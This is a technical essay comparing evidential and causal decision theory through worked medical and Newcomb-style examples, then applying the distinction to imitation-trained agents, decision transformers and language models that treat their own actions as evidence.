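The original post's defence of EDT rests on the same idea. People who throw away expensive things tend to be rich, but nobody should throw away a television in the hope of turning out to be rich. The post's author blamed such mistakes on a naive choice of reference class. In the smoking lesion problem, if everyone were a naive EDT agent that didn't know whether it had the lesion, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion could not correlate. The correlation must come from people who choose in some other way, and they are the wrong reference class for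 the agent. The author could not define the right class more precisely than sufficiently similar agents in sufficiently similar circumstances, and he later retracted the argument.

One critic pointed out that the argument would also exclude evidence the agent needs. Suppose everyone who has ever fallen off a cliff was drunk and none of them was following EDT. An agent that dismissed their records for that reason would have no grounds for expecting a fall to kill it. It should keep the correlation between falling and death and drop the one between smoking and cancer, but the chain drunk → fall → death and the fork smoking ← lesion → cancer can have the same joint distribution. To tell which correlation will persist after a change in how people choose, the agent must know which one runs through the causes of the choice.

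The commenter who gave the most careful version of the reply distinguished the event "I give this patient the drug" from the event "a doctor in the records gave a patient the drug". In the records, treatment is evidence of frailty because doctors responded to poor vitals. The agent decides by studying the data set, and the new patient's hidden health does not influence that decision. Conditioning on "I give the drug" therefore gives the agent no evidence about whether this patient is frail. Another participant said that the agent needs the probability of death given that an EDT agent prescribes the drug, and that the records contain no EDT agents.

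### Solving the HIV problem one decision at a time

The commenter also described how such an agent would handle the two-stage problem, which we can check against the constructed records. The agent starts with the later decision. If the patient has had the first treatment and now has poor vitals, the agent conditions on both facts, because it has observed them, and compares the death rates for its two options, which are 47.5% with the second treatment and 52.5% without it. If the vitals are good, the rates are 26.7% and 31.7%. The agent gives the second treatment in both cases. It does the same for patients who missed the first treatment, whose death rates with and without the second are 48.3% and 53.3% if their vitals are poor, and 27.5% and 32.5% if they are good.

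The agent can now make the earlier decision, knowing what it will do later. Of patients who get the first treatment, 40% later have poor vitals, so the probability of death is 0.4 × 47.5% + 0.6 × 26.7% = 35%. Without the first treatment, 60% have poor vitals and the probability is 0.6 × 48.3% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 40%. The agent therefore gives both treatments. The overall death rates after the first decision, 37.9% and 42.1%, would have been slightly inaccurate estimates because they depend on what the doctors did next, not on what the agent will do.

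Every number in this calculation is an ordinary conditional frequency, and the result of 35% agrees with the g-formula. Shpitser objected that one can't simply condition on the vitals, because they are also an effect of the first treatment. That objection applies to an agent that evaluates both treatments at once. An agent that decides in stages conditions on the vitals only after it has seen them, when the first treatment has already been given.

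The agent still needed the graph to know that 47.5% and 52.5% were the right frequencies for its own patient. They are right if the doctors relied only on the file. If the doctors noticed frailty, as in the right-hand column of the table, the agent would get the same numbers from the same steps and give a harmful drug. The commenter openly relied on this knowledge when he justified the step by saying that only what the agent had observed influenced the second treatment.

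So Shpitser was right that the joint distribution of the records is not enough, but his further claim that an agent with causal knowledge is by definition using CDT is much weaker. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent can know the full causal graph, including that its choice has no influence on the boxes, and still take only the opaque box. It uses the graph to form its beliefs and then conditions on its act, while a CDT agent with the same graph treats its act as an intervention. The commenter compared Shpitser's rule to forbidding Pythagoras's theorem because it belongs to some other decision theory. He also asked whether a paper would count as using CDT if it used causal analysis to test whether a drug affects cancer but recommended nothing.

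The philosopher Olav Vassend defends a more careful form of Shpitser's claim in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022). Vassend worries that EDT becomes empty if its supporters may get their probabilities any way they like. They could stipulate that the probability of cancer given smoking equals the probability of cancer given do(smoking), and so copy every verdict of CDT. Vassend concludes that there must be limits on how an EDT agent may justify its beliefs. One natural limit is that a conditional probability must be the agent's honest expectation of what it would find if it performed the act. This expectation matches the interventional probability in the drug case but not in Newcomb's problem, so the two theories remain distinct. But evidentialists lose one of their first arguments, that EDT does without causation, because an agent that needs to know how doctors chose still relies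 on causation.

### The tickle defence

In 1982, Ellery Eells proposed a way for an EDT agent to avoid the mistake in the lesion case without using reference classes. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", then an agent that notices its craving gets no further evidence about the lesion from smoking.

For example, suppose that half of all people have the lesion. It gives 80% of its carriers a craving, compared with 20% of other people, and 90% of those with a craving smoke, compared with 10% of those without. Then 74% of smokers have the lesion but only 26% of non-smokers do, and this correlation leads a naive EDT agent to abstain. Among people with a craving, however, 80% have the lesion whether they smoke or not. For an agent that knows it has a craving, abstaining doesn't lower the probability that it has the lesion, so it smokes. In Vassend's terms, the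 craving, or tickle, lies on the path between the gene and smoking, and conditioning on it has the same effect as conditioning on the gene. The recorded vitals played the same role for the second HIV treatment. An agent that learns by trial and error can also use its own inclination as evidence in this way.

The tickle defence assumes that the agent can detect its craving and that the lesion affects its choice in no other way. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, a man wakes in a dark room without a clock. He has always gone back to sleep when he woke before seven and got up when he woke later. His boss gets up at seven. If staying in bed is evidence that it is early, an EDT agent in his position might stay there in the hope that the boss is still asleep. If the man decides by how rested he feels, that feeling is the tickle, and once he takes it into account, staying in bed tells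 him nothing more about the time. But if the hour also influences him through something he can't notice, staying in bed is still evidence that it is early.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that already knows its inclination may learn nothing more about the prediction from acting on it, in which case the defence implies that it should take both boxes. Richard Jeffrey's related proposal has the agent condition on having decided on an option, separately from carrying it out. Eells and Jeffrey thus bring EDT closer to CDT. Evidentialists will welcome this in the lesion case, but those who adopted EDT to win the million will not want it in Newcomb's problem.

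### One probability model for the records and the new case

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour formalized the commenter's distinction in 1994. They argued that much of the dispute between the two theories depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action taken to bring it about. To represent the action, one adds to the causal graph a variable with an arrow into the treatment. If one value of this variable means "someone sets the treatment to x", conditioning on that value gives exactly the distribution under do(x), even though the calculation uses only conditional probabilities.

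In 2019, Finnian Lattimore and David Rohde carried this through in Bayesian statistics. They put the records and the new case into one probability model and applied nothing but Bayes' rule. For the simple drug records, with severity of illness z, the calculation looks like this:

P(y\* | a\*, D) = ∫ [Σ_z P(y\* | a\*, z, θ) P(z | θ)] P(θ | D) dθ

D is the set of records, a\* and y\* are the new patient's treatment and outcome, and θ is the set of unknown rates: how common severe illness is, and how often people of each kind die with and without the drug. The agent learns θ from the records and then predicts the new patient's outcome. With plentiful records, the bracket becomes the adjustment formula, and the agent gets 27.5% and 35%, as in the first example.

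The model contains two assumptions that Bayes' rule does not provide: the death rates in θ are the same for the new patient as for the old ones, and the new patient's illness is independent of a\*. If the agent instead treated its patient as one more row in the file, with doctors still tending to treat severe cases, the weight P(z | θ) would become P(z | a\*, θ), and Bayes' rule would give the misleading 41% and 20%. So Bayes' rule can replace the do-operator as a method of calculation, but someone still has to choose the model.

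Uncertainty about the graph doesn't change this. Suppose that, for the HIV table, the agent gives 80% probability to the story in which doctors used only the file and 20% to the other. Its expected death rate for the patient with poor vitals is 0.8 × 47.5% + 0.2 × 48.5% = 47.7% with the second treatment and 50.7% without, so it treats. Because both stories predict the same records, no quantity of records will move it from 80%. If it had started below 50%, it would withhold the second treatment and never learn from those records that it was wrong. A Bayesian agent can hold beliefs about causes, as Shpitser's critics said, but here those beliefs come entirely from outside the data.

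The statistician Philip Dawid has spent more than twenty years developing an approach that states such assumptions without the word "cause". He uses a regime indicator, F, which marks where a distribution comes from. F is idle when people choose treatments in their usual way, and it has the value a when someone imposes treatment a. F has no probability of its own and only serves as something to condition on. The assumptions then say which distributions stay the same when the regime changes. The simplest one is

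Y ⊥ F | A

which means that once the treatment is known, the outcome has the same distribution whether the patient's doctor chose the treatment or someone imposed it. This holds in a randomised trial and fails in the drug records.

In Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, a reply to comments by Shpitser, three assumptions of this kind are enough to prove the front-door formula. Applied to the problem about gut bacteria, they are as follows. The unrecorded predisposition U is equally common in every regime. The bacteria W depend only on the practice A, in the same way in every regime. And cancer depends only on U and W, again in the same way. The probability of cancer under an imposed a is then

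Σ_w P(w | a) Σ_u P(y | w, u) P(u)

The inner sum contains the unrecorded U, but the same assumptions make it equal to Σ_a′ P(y | w, a′) P(a′), which the agent can compute. With the earlier figures, both expressions give 30% for people with the bacteria and 40% for people without. Averaging these using a 90% chance of having the bacteria gives the same 31% as before, and using a 10% chance gives the same 39%. Unlike Dawid's proof, the usual one also uses a hypothetical intervention that directly sets whether a person has the bacteria.

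Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, gives another proof within the same approach. It uses the treatment each person would have chosen if left alone, instead of the predisposition. That choice still exists when someone imposes a different treatment, and a′ in the formula ranges over its possible values. The choice stands in for the hidden predisposition, much as a craving stands in for a lesion. Shpitser liked that the approach allows interventions on some variables and not others, which he thought closer to how subject experts reason, but he expected it to make general proofs harder to find.

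Shpitser was less sympathetic to the idea that causal inference exists to support decisions. He pointed out that researchers conduct many studies to establish a relationship of scientific interest, and that these affect policy or clinical practice only indirectly, if at all. Dawid called this a fair point but said it applied equally to the rival frameworks. In partial defence, he said that scientists often need to apply a finding outside the setting of the study, and that his assumptions describe exactly that step. Shpitser's remark also weakens his own position of nine years earlier, because if most causal inference isn't about decisions, using its methods can't be enough to make someone a causal decision theorist.

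Whether Dawid's linking assumptions are causal depends partly on how one defines "causal". They are stated only in terms of regimes and conditional independence, and Dawid insists that they need no graph. He also observes that nearly the same mathematics covers any move from one setting to another, so an evidentialist could regard them as ordinary induction, like expecting a drug that worked in one hospital to work in the next. But they describe what would happen under an intervention, and records from the idle regime can't confirm them, because the two stories in the HIV table imply the same idle-regime records but different results under the intervention. In this sense the assumptions contain the same information as the arrows of a causal graph. An evidentialist can accept them without accepting CDT, but can't derive them from the data.

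### Choices on which the theories still differ

Regimes also make the remaining disagreement between EDT and CDT easier to see. In the drug case, both agents believe that the patient's hidden health is independent of what they decide. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent treats its own decision as evidence about the trait that the predictor read, however freely it deliberates, while a CDT agent evaluates its choice as if a coin toss had made it. More or better data would not resolve this disagreement, since the agents may agree about every fact in the problem. Shpitser thought that CDT went wrong here because its interventions can't represent linked decisions, and he wanted to extend the theory.

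EDT does worse with some other predictors. Benya Fallenstein described an EDT agent that, to receive good news, pays a researcher who can predict it. In an invented case of that kind, a storm may have sunk the agent's ship, which is worth $1,000,000. A researcher who is never wrong knows what happened and predicts what the agent will do. He sends a letter asking for $10,000 if either the ship is safe and the agent will pay, or the ship is lost and the agent will refuse. When the letter comes, paying is proof that the ship is safe and refusing is proof that it has sunk, so an EDT agent pays. But agents that pay lose their ships just as often as agents that refuse, and they also lose $10,000 whenever their ship is safe. Evidentialists therefore can't argue, as they can in Newcomb's problem, that agents of their kind end up richer.

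A comment on Fallenstein's post considers whether a tickle would keep the agent from paying. An agent that could foresee its own decision would already know what the letter meant for its ship, and would gain nothing by paying. But some formal agents follow a "chicken rule" of taking any action they can prove they will not take, which prevents them from proving in advance what they will do. Such an agent cannot foresee its decision but still knows that the researcher has predicted correctly, so it seems it would pay.

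Vassend looks for a difference between CDT and EDT in an everyday case with no predictor and no confounder: a computer that usually works but occasionally freezes. Its owner has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby, so it is best to leave the computer alone. Two beliefs support this choice: leaving the computer alone will not affect how likely it is to work, and tinkering will make it less likely to work. Vassend argues that a CDT agent can hold both beliefs but an EDT agent can't.

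In Vassend's formal model, a machine works when a part X is in the same state as a condition U, to which X normally adjusts. Suppose U has two equally likely states and X matches it 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time. Forcing X into a fixed state breaks its connection with U, and the machine then works only 50% of the time. For a CDT agent, doing nothing leaves the causal graph unchanged, so the probability that the machine works stays at 90%. For an EDT agent, the overall probability that the machine works must be a weighted average of its probabilities given each act. If those are 90% for doing nothing and 50% for either way of forcing X, the average is below 90%, so doing nothing raises the probability that the machine works. Vassend proves this for any number of acts, assuming only that agents' beliefs are consistent with some assignment of probabilities to their own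 acts, not that they actually make one.

The proof requires that assignment to give tinkering some probability. If it gives doing nothing a probability of one, the average is exactly 90% and both beliefs are consistent. An agent that gives tinkering a 20% chance can consistently expect the computer to work with probability 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, which rises to 90% if it leaves the computer alone. Going to the cinema is evidence that one's computer will work, because a person at the cinema isn't tinkering with it. Vassend considers this reply and objects that the owner's prior belief should plausibly come from how the computer has behaved in the past. But it behaved that way while nobody was interfering, so an EDT agent can use the same experience for its probability given doing nothing. Both agents leave the computer alone and differ only in how they represent the reason.

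An older complaint, made by David Lewis in 1981, is that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and approves of avoiding unwelcome information. Newcomb's problem seems to supply an example if the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent that looks will take both boxes, because whatever it sees, both are worth $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. If the predictor is 95% reliable whether or not the agent looks, the agent expects $51,000 if it looks and $950,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $899,000 to avoid looking. A CDT agent takes both boxes in either case and would pay nothing.

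An evidentialist can reply that the blindfold is worth the money, since agents that look leave with less. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem does not prove it. Other theories also recommend taking one box, including functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses the output of its algorithm, so the recommendation alone can't show that an agent is hiding from the news. They offer a new case in support of Lewis's charge. If it succeeds, a defender of EDT can't answer the charge just by defending one-boxing.

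## Agents trained on recordings of others' behaviour

Many AI agents start out as predictors. Developers record people or programs performing a task, train a model to predict each action from what came before it, and then have the model take the actions it predicts. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. Large language models begin the same way, with human writing as the recordings and the next word as the action. The recordings are observational data, because the people in them acted for their own reasons, which the recordings often leave out.

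EDT's defenders on LessWrong distinguished the agent's own acts from those of the doctors in its files. Ordinary training does not teach a model this distinction, because it receives its own past actions in the same form as recorded ones. A model that predicts an expert perfectly may therefore do much worse than the expert when it acts.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates one such failure with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A version with random payouts shows more of the mechanism. Suppose the better box pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and each box is equally likely to be the better one at the start of a session. An expert knows which box is better and opens it in every round of the session. The recordings show which box the expert opened and whether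 it paid out, but not what the expert knew.

A model trained to imitate the expert now plays a session of its own. The expert opened box 1 in half of the sessions, so the model picks at random, and let's say it picks box 1. The expert never opened box 1 unless it was better, so conditioning on the choice gives

P(1 better | open 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to box 1 being better, although it chose the box without any information. If the box pays nothing, the model still opens it for the rest of the session, because no failure can lower a probability of 1. A model that has only learned that the expert never switched will do the same, even without an explicit representation of a "better box".

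Treating the choice as an intervention removes the factor that describes how the expert chose. The choice then leaves the probability at 0.5, and only the result can change it. After one failure,

P(1 better | do(open 1), no payout) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2

The model will probably open box 2 next. If it opens box 1 again and gets nothing, the probability falls to about 0.06.

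An expert who sometimes errs causes the same problem. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot-machine arms, one of which paid with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Their expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that conditions on its own choice of an arm multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than any given other, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then fails to pay, the model divides those odds by only 3, which leaves them twice as high as before the choice.

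Each method had three runs of 20 rounds. One of the conditioning models pulled the same bad arm in 19 rounds, another pulled a different bad arm in 14, and the third settled on the best arm. All three models that treated their choices as interventions found the best arm. Over the last five rounds of each run, they pulled it 14 times out of 15. Three runs per method are only an illustration, but the calculation of the odds doesn't depend on them.

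An EDT agent with accurate beliefs about its own choice would not make this mistake. It would know that it had picked a box at random, so its choice of box 1 would be no evidence about the boxes. The mistake comes from treating "I opened box 1" as if it were "the expert opened box 1". Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, avoids this without using any causal terms. As Ortega and colleagues explain, it treats an action as a label that selects a probability distribution, not as a random event that carries information. Dawid's regime indicator works in much the same way.

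### The Bayesian control rule

The correction is older than the language models it now applies to. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, consider a designer who has a suitable expert for each environment an agent might face but doesn't know which environment it will be. Let m stand for an environment together with its expert. Their Bayesian control rule chooses the next action with probability

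P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) = Σ_m P(aₜ₊₁ | m, history) P(m | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ)

where the a's are the agent's actions and the o's its observations. The weight on each m starts at its prior probability. After each observation, the agent multiplies the weight by the probability that m gave to that observation, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its own actions never enter this update as evidence.

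To explain why, Ortega and Braun compare the agent after each action to a statistician who has observed one value of a time series and uses her model to simulate the next. She would not treat the simulated value as new data, since it only reflects what she already believed. But if the source of the series reads her simulated value and responds to it, she should learn from the response, and to interpret it she has to take into account the value she sent.

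With the two boxes, an agent following the rule picks one at random in the first round and is right half the time. In the second round it opens the better box 68% of the time, whereas an agent that always opened the more probable box would be right 80% of the time. The rule does worse in that round because the agent copies each expert in proportion to that expert's probability, which is called Thompson sampling. But the agent also keeps trying actions that look inferior, which may reveal that they are not.

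Ortega and Braun prove that the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert under certain conditions, one of which is that the evidence must not fluctuate too much from one run to another. If two hypotheses make the same predictions everywhere the agent's current behaviour takes it, no evidence can separate them until the agent behaves differently for long enough to reach a situation where their predictions differ. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) later applied the rule to control problems with unknown dynamics.

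Applying the rule requires a causal model that includes what the expert knew. In the box example, the calculation of 0.2 used the payout rate of the worse box, which can't be estimated from the recordings because the expert never opened that box. Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model without writing down such a causal model. During training, the model chooses its own actions, and an expert who knows the hidden facts reports at each step what it would have done. The model learns to predict these reports. Box 1 is the better one in 20% of the training sessions in which the model opened box 1 and got nothing. The expert therefore names box 1 in 20% of those sessions, and the model learns the right probability.

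This "counterfactual teaching" requires an expert who is present. Suppose the trainer has only recordings, and the model opens box 1 where the expert opened box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer can't continue from a different recording that begins with box 1, because in that session box 1 was the better box. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of events. The problem is a failure of identification, as when doctors choose treatments using unrecorded information that also predicts survival.

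Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, propose retraining the model on its own actions and their consequences, a remedy that needs no expert. A model that picks boxes blindly will find that choosing box 1 succeeds half the time, and the new data will no longer link its choice to hidden knowledge. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining eliminates these delusions, and they observed the effect in small models playing simple games. Retraining helps when the new data include the environment's response. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on its own text will only confirm its delusions, but this is consistent with the result because that text contains only the model's side of the exchange.

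### Signs of the error in language models

In a conversation, a language model's input mixes the user's words with the model's own. Ortega and colleagues argue that the model should treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions, but ordinary next-word prediction treats both as observations. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the claim with more confidence. The two treatments give almost the same predictions if the conversation already reveals everything that a human writer would have known.

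*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors in a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of those tested without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't count twice. By turn 100, accuracy had fallen even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further when the history contained more errors.

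Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned in writing before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict likely text makes it continue an error-filled history with more errors. In the box example's terms, the hidden variable would be the competence of whoever wrote the earlier answers. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it directly. The effect probably also depends on the difficulty of each step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter, which models only had to increase by one, stayed accurate where the running total failed.

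Slot-machine tasks resemble the five-armed simulation more closely. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "frequency bias", in which language models repeat the action that appears most often in their input even when it gives poor rewards. The bias seems to come from training on text, and the paper proposes reinforcement learning to counter it. One larger model, Gemma2 27B, did not show the bias but kept choosing whichever action had given the best rewards so far. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that this greedy habit can survive training on the task itself. Trained models stopped exploring sooner than the original model and more often permanently abandoned the best arm. In each run, they chose the best arm either almost always or almost never. Records of such runs could look much like those of Ortega's deluded models, so repetition alone does not show that a model is treating its own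 actions as evidence.

Developers of language models also create informed experts on purpose. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a student learns from a teacher that has the same parameters but receives extra information, such as a solution to the problem. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on attempts that had gone wrong. Given the reference solution, the teacher recovered the correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. But the student doesn't have access to the teacher's solution, so at best it learns the average of what the teacher would do across the possible solutions.

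*PAST* (2026) proves that this average can be worthless, using the task of writing a string of identical bits. The student tosses a fair coin for each bit, so with ten bits it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt and repeats it in every position, so its own strings always succeed. But as far as the student can tell at each step, that last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The teacher's average advice is therefore to toss a coin, and training changes nothing. If the student instead imitated the teacher's own strings, it would learn to repeat its first bit and would always succeed. Using its own action as a guide does no harm in that case, because success requires only that the bits match, not that they reflect a fact about the world.

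In practice, giving the teacher extra information can help as well as harm. *DOPD* (2026) found that giving this information to only one of the two models improved performance slightly early in training but worsened it later. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), notes that a teacher given the answer stops hesitating, and ranks the final answer as the riskiest information to provide.

### Copying a response to the wrong cause

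Even a model that sees everything the expert saw may not learn which parts the expert was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on video of the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on.

Such a model can score well on recorded data. Suppose that in 1,000 frames of video the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each, and that the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking episode and the first frame after it, which makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. But a car controlled by this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking.

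The driver's actions affect what the camera records next, so an effect of braking, such as the brake light on the dashboard, becomes a good predictor of further braking. The driver's reasons for braking produce this correlation, and they are absent when the model takes over. The light predicts braking in the recordings, but turning it on by hand would not make a driver brake. De Haan and colleagues therefore describe the right policy as one that models how the expert would act under interventions on the input.

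A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V offers evidence from a realistic setting. Two models with the same architecture learned from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
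| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the collision comparison is weaker evidence than the distance comparison. The experiment can't show which part of the path made the model drive worse.

In their own experiments, De Haan and colleagues added one misleading input, the expert's previous action. They used two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a number in a corner of the screen. Models trained on the same demonstrations without this input approached the expert's score when there were enough demonstrations. Models given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match them, or never did. In Pong, the models given the previous action again predicted held-out recordings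 better but scored worse.

The proposed remedy is to find the true causes by experiment. If the input has n variables, each of which may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act under any of them by ignoring the variables that a given graph left out. They then let it play under different graphs and used the scores to choose which variables to keep. On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the correct graph within tens of episodes. A rival method, which matches the learner's behaviour to the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper.

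For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Even 30 variables allow more than a billion graphs, so they estimated each variable's contribution separately instead of testing every combination. The method recovered the lost performance on Pong and UpNDown and improved it on Enduro. Asking an expert what to do, instead of using scores from trial episodes, worked on the simpler tasks but not on Atari. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from distractions. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's variables together, the average score fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

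Later work narrowed the problem and looked for remedies that were easier to apply. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focused on models that repeat the previous action, which allowed it to correct them without any trial runs. The problem persists in robotics. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee with a bowl always next to the cup. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked as extra evidence of what they were responding to.

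The same confusion can affect learned reward functions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study in which robots learned reward functions from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In all three tasks, the learned functions rewarded the wrong features, even when trained on large numbers of choices. Developers of language models also train reward models on human preferences, so there is reason to check those models for the same problem, although robot tasks can't show how often it occurs in text.

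### Asking for a good outcome

An agent trained to imitate every recording in a dataset copies the bad behaviour along with the good. One way to get better behaviour is to include in the training data how well each recorded episode turned out. The decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns to predict actions from the situation and the total reward, or return, that followed. At the time of use, the user enters a high return and the agent takes the action the model predicts.

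This goes wrong when luck affects the return. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, while a safe option always pays 1. Everyone in the recordings who got 10 had gambled, so a model asked for a return of 10 will always gamble. On average it will get

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

An EDT agent would take the safe option, whose expected utility is 1, compared with −8 for the gamble. A CDT agent would do the same, because nothing in the example confounds the choice with the result. The decision transformer instead conditions on the outcome and predicts which action usually preceded it, so it uses P(action | return), whereas EDT uses P(return | action).

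Asking the model for a lower return doesn't reliably solve the problem. If half the people in the recordings gambled, a model asked for a return of at least 1 will gamble about 9% of the time. If 99% of them gambled, it will gamble 91% of the time, because the few gamblers who succeeded still outnumber the people who played safe. EDT's expected utility for each action would be the same in both cases.

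Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that this kind of model can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 10 does not meet this condition, because it shows that the gamble paid off. Their method, ESPER, groups recorded episodes so that an episode's group gives no information about luck, then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the example above, the gamblers would form one group with an average of −8, and the others would form a group with an average of 1. A model asked for the highest available average then avoids the gamble.

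The experiments compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The tasks were a small gambling problem and versions of Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048 with random elements. The best possible score on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
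| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the decision transformer is doubtful, because elsewhere Paster and colleagues give its highest average return as 0.2. ESPER's return is higher than either figure. In the game 2048, increasing the decision transformer's data from 5% of the dataset to all five million frames made no difference, as one would expect if the fault lies in what the model predicts. ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves, and its training can be unstable. Its averages also come from the recordings, so an unrecorded confounder could still bias them.

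Douglas and colleagues found a related error that arises even when the best strategy involves no luck. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose the recorded players chose at random. A quarter of all games then start with a heart and win, while only an eighth consist of three diamonds. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a model trained on these games and asked to win also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would go on to play diamonds and win every time. Starting with a heart is the better choice only for a player who will choose at random in the later rounds. The agent that solved the HIV problem one decision at a time avoided this mistake by settling its later choice first.

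Retraining on its own games helps the model here too. The probability that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove convergence for tasks that an agent either wins or loses. Their result does not show that retraining would fix a model that is always conditioned on a return of 10 in the gambling example, because after one round all of its data would come from gambles.

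### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model can still learn from recordings how to find out about causes, provided that it can run its own experiments when it acts. They are replying to Pearl's argument that systems which only fit observed data can't reason about actions or experiments.

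In the main test, five variables, A to E, influenced one another according to a causal graph that changed in every episode. A recorded expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The model learned only by imitating these recordings, in which D never influenced E. It then acted in new episodes where D was the most important means of influencing E. The model discovered the link by experiment and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of rules based on correlations or on repeating whatever had worked best.

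A harder version had ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, and a cue marked those five. The model learned to experiment on exactly the marked variables, including combinations it had never seen marked together. Follow-up tests confirmed that the model had to intervene when it acted, rather than just watch.

This result is consistent with the two-box example because the expert there acted on knowledge that the recordings left out. Lampinen's expert chose its first experiments independently of the hidden graph, and the graph affected its later actions only through results that were in the recordings. When a model copies those experiments, its own choices therefore give it no false evidence about the graph. The HIV problem was solvable for the same reason.

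Lampinen and colleagues add that learning passively is not the same as learning from observational data. Someone who only reads a report of an experiment is still learning from experimental data, and the text that language models learn from includes many such reports. Researchers disagree about whether a model can use them for anything new. Willig and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues cite, argue that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". On that view, a model that correctly answers that smoking causes cancer may only be repeating a sentence from its training data.

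A test can separate reasoning from recall only if it uses causal facts that no training text could supply. For the imitation models, causal graphs that change in every episode meet this requirement. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In each episode, the feature that mattered was colour, shape or texture, and the model had to discover which by altering objects and seeing whether it got a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the features. Chinchilla could solve episodes that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected prompts that worked well on the other two features, and all three features were familiar concepts. The test is therefore good evidence that the model was not only reciting its training text,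 but weaker evidence that it would experiment sensibly without such help.

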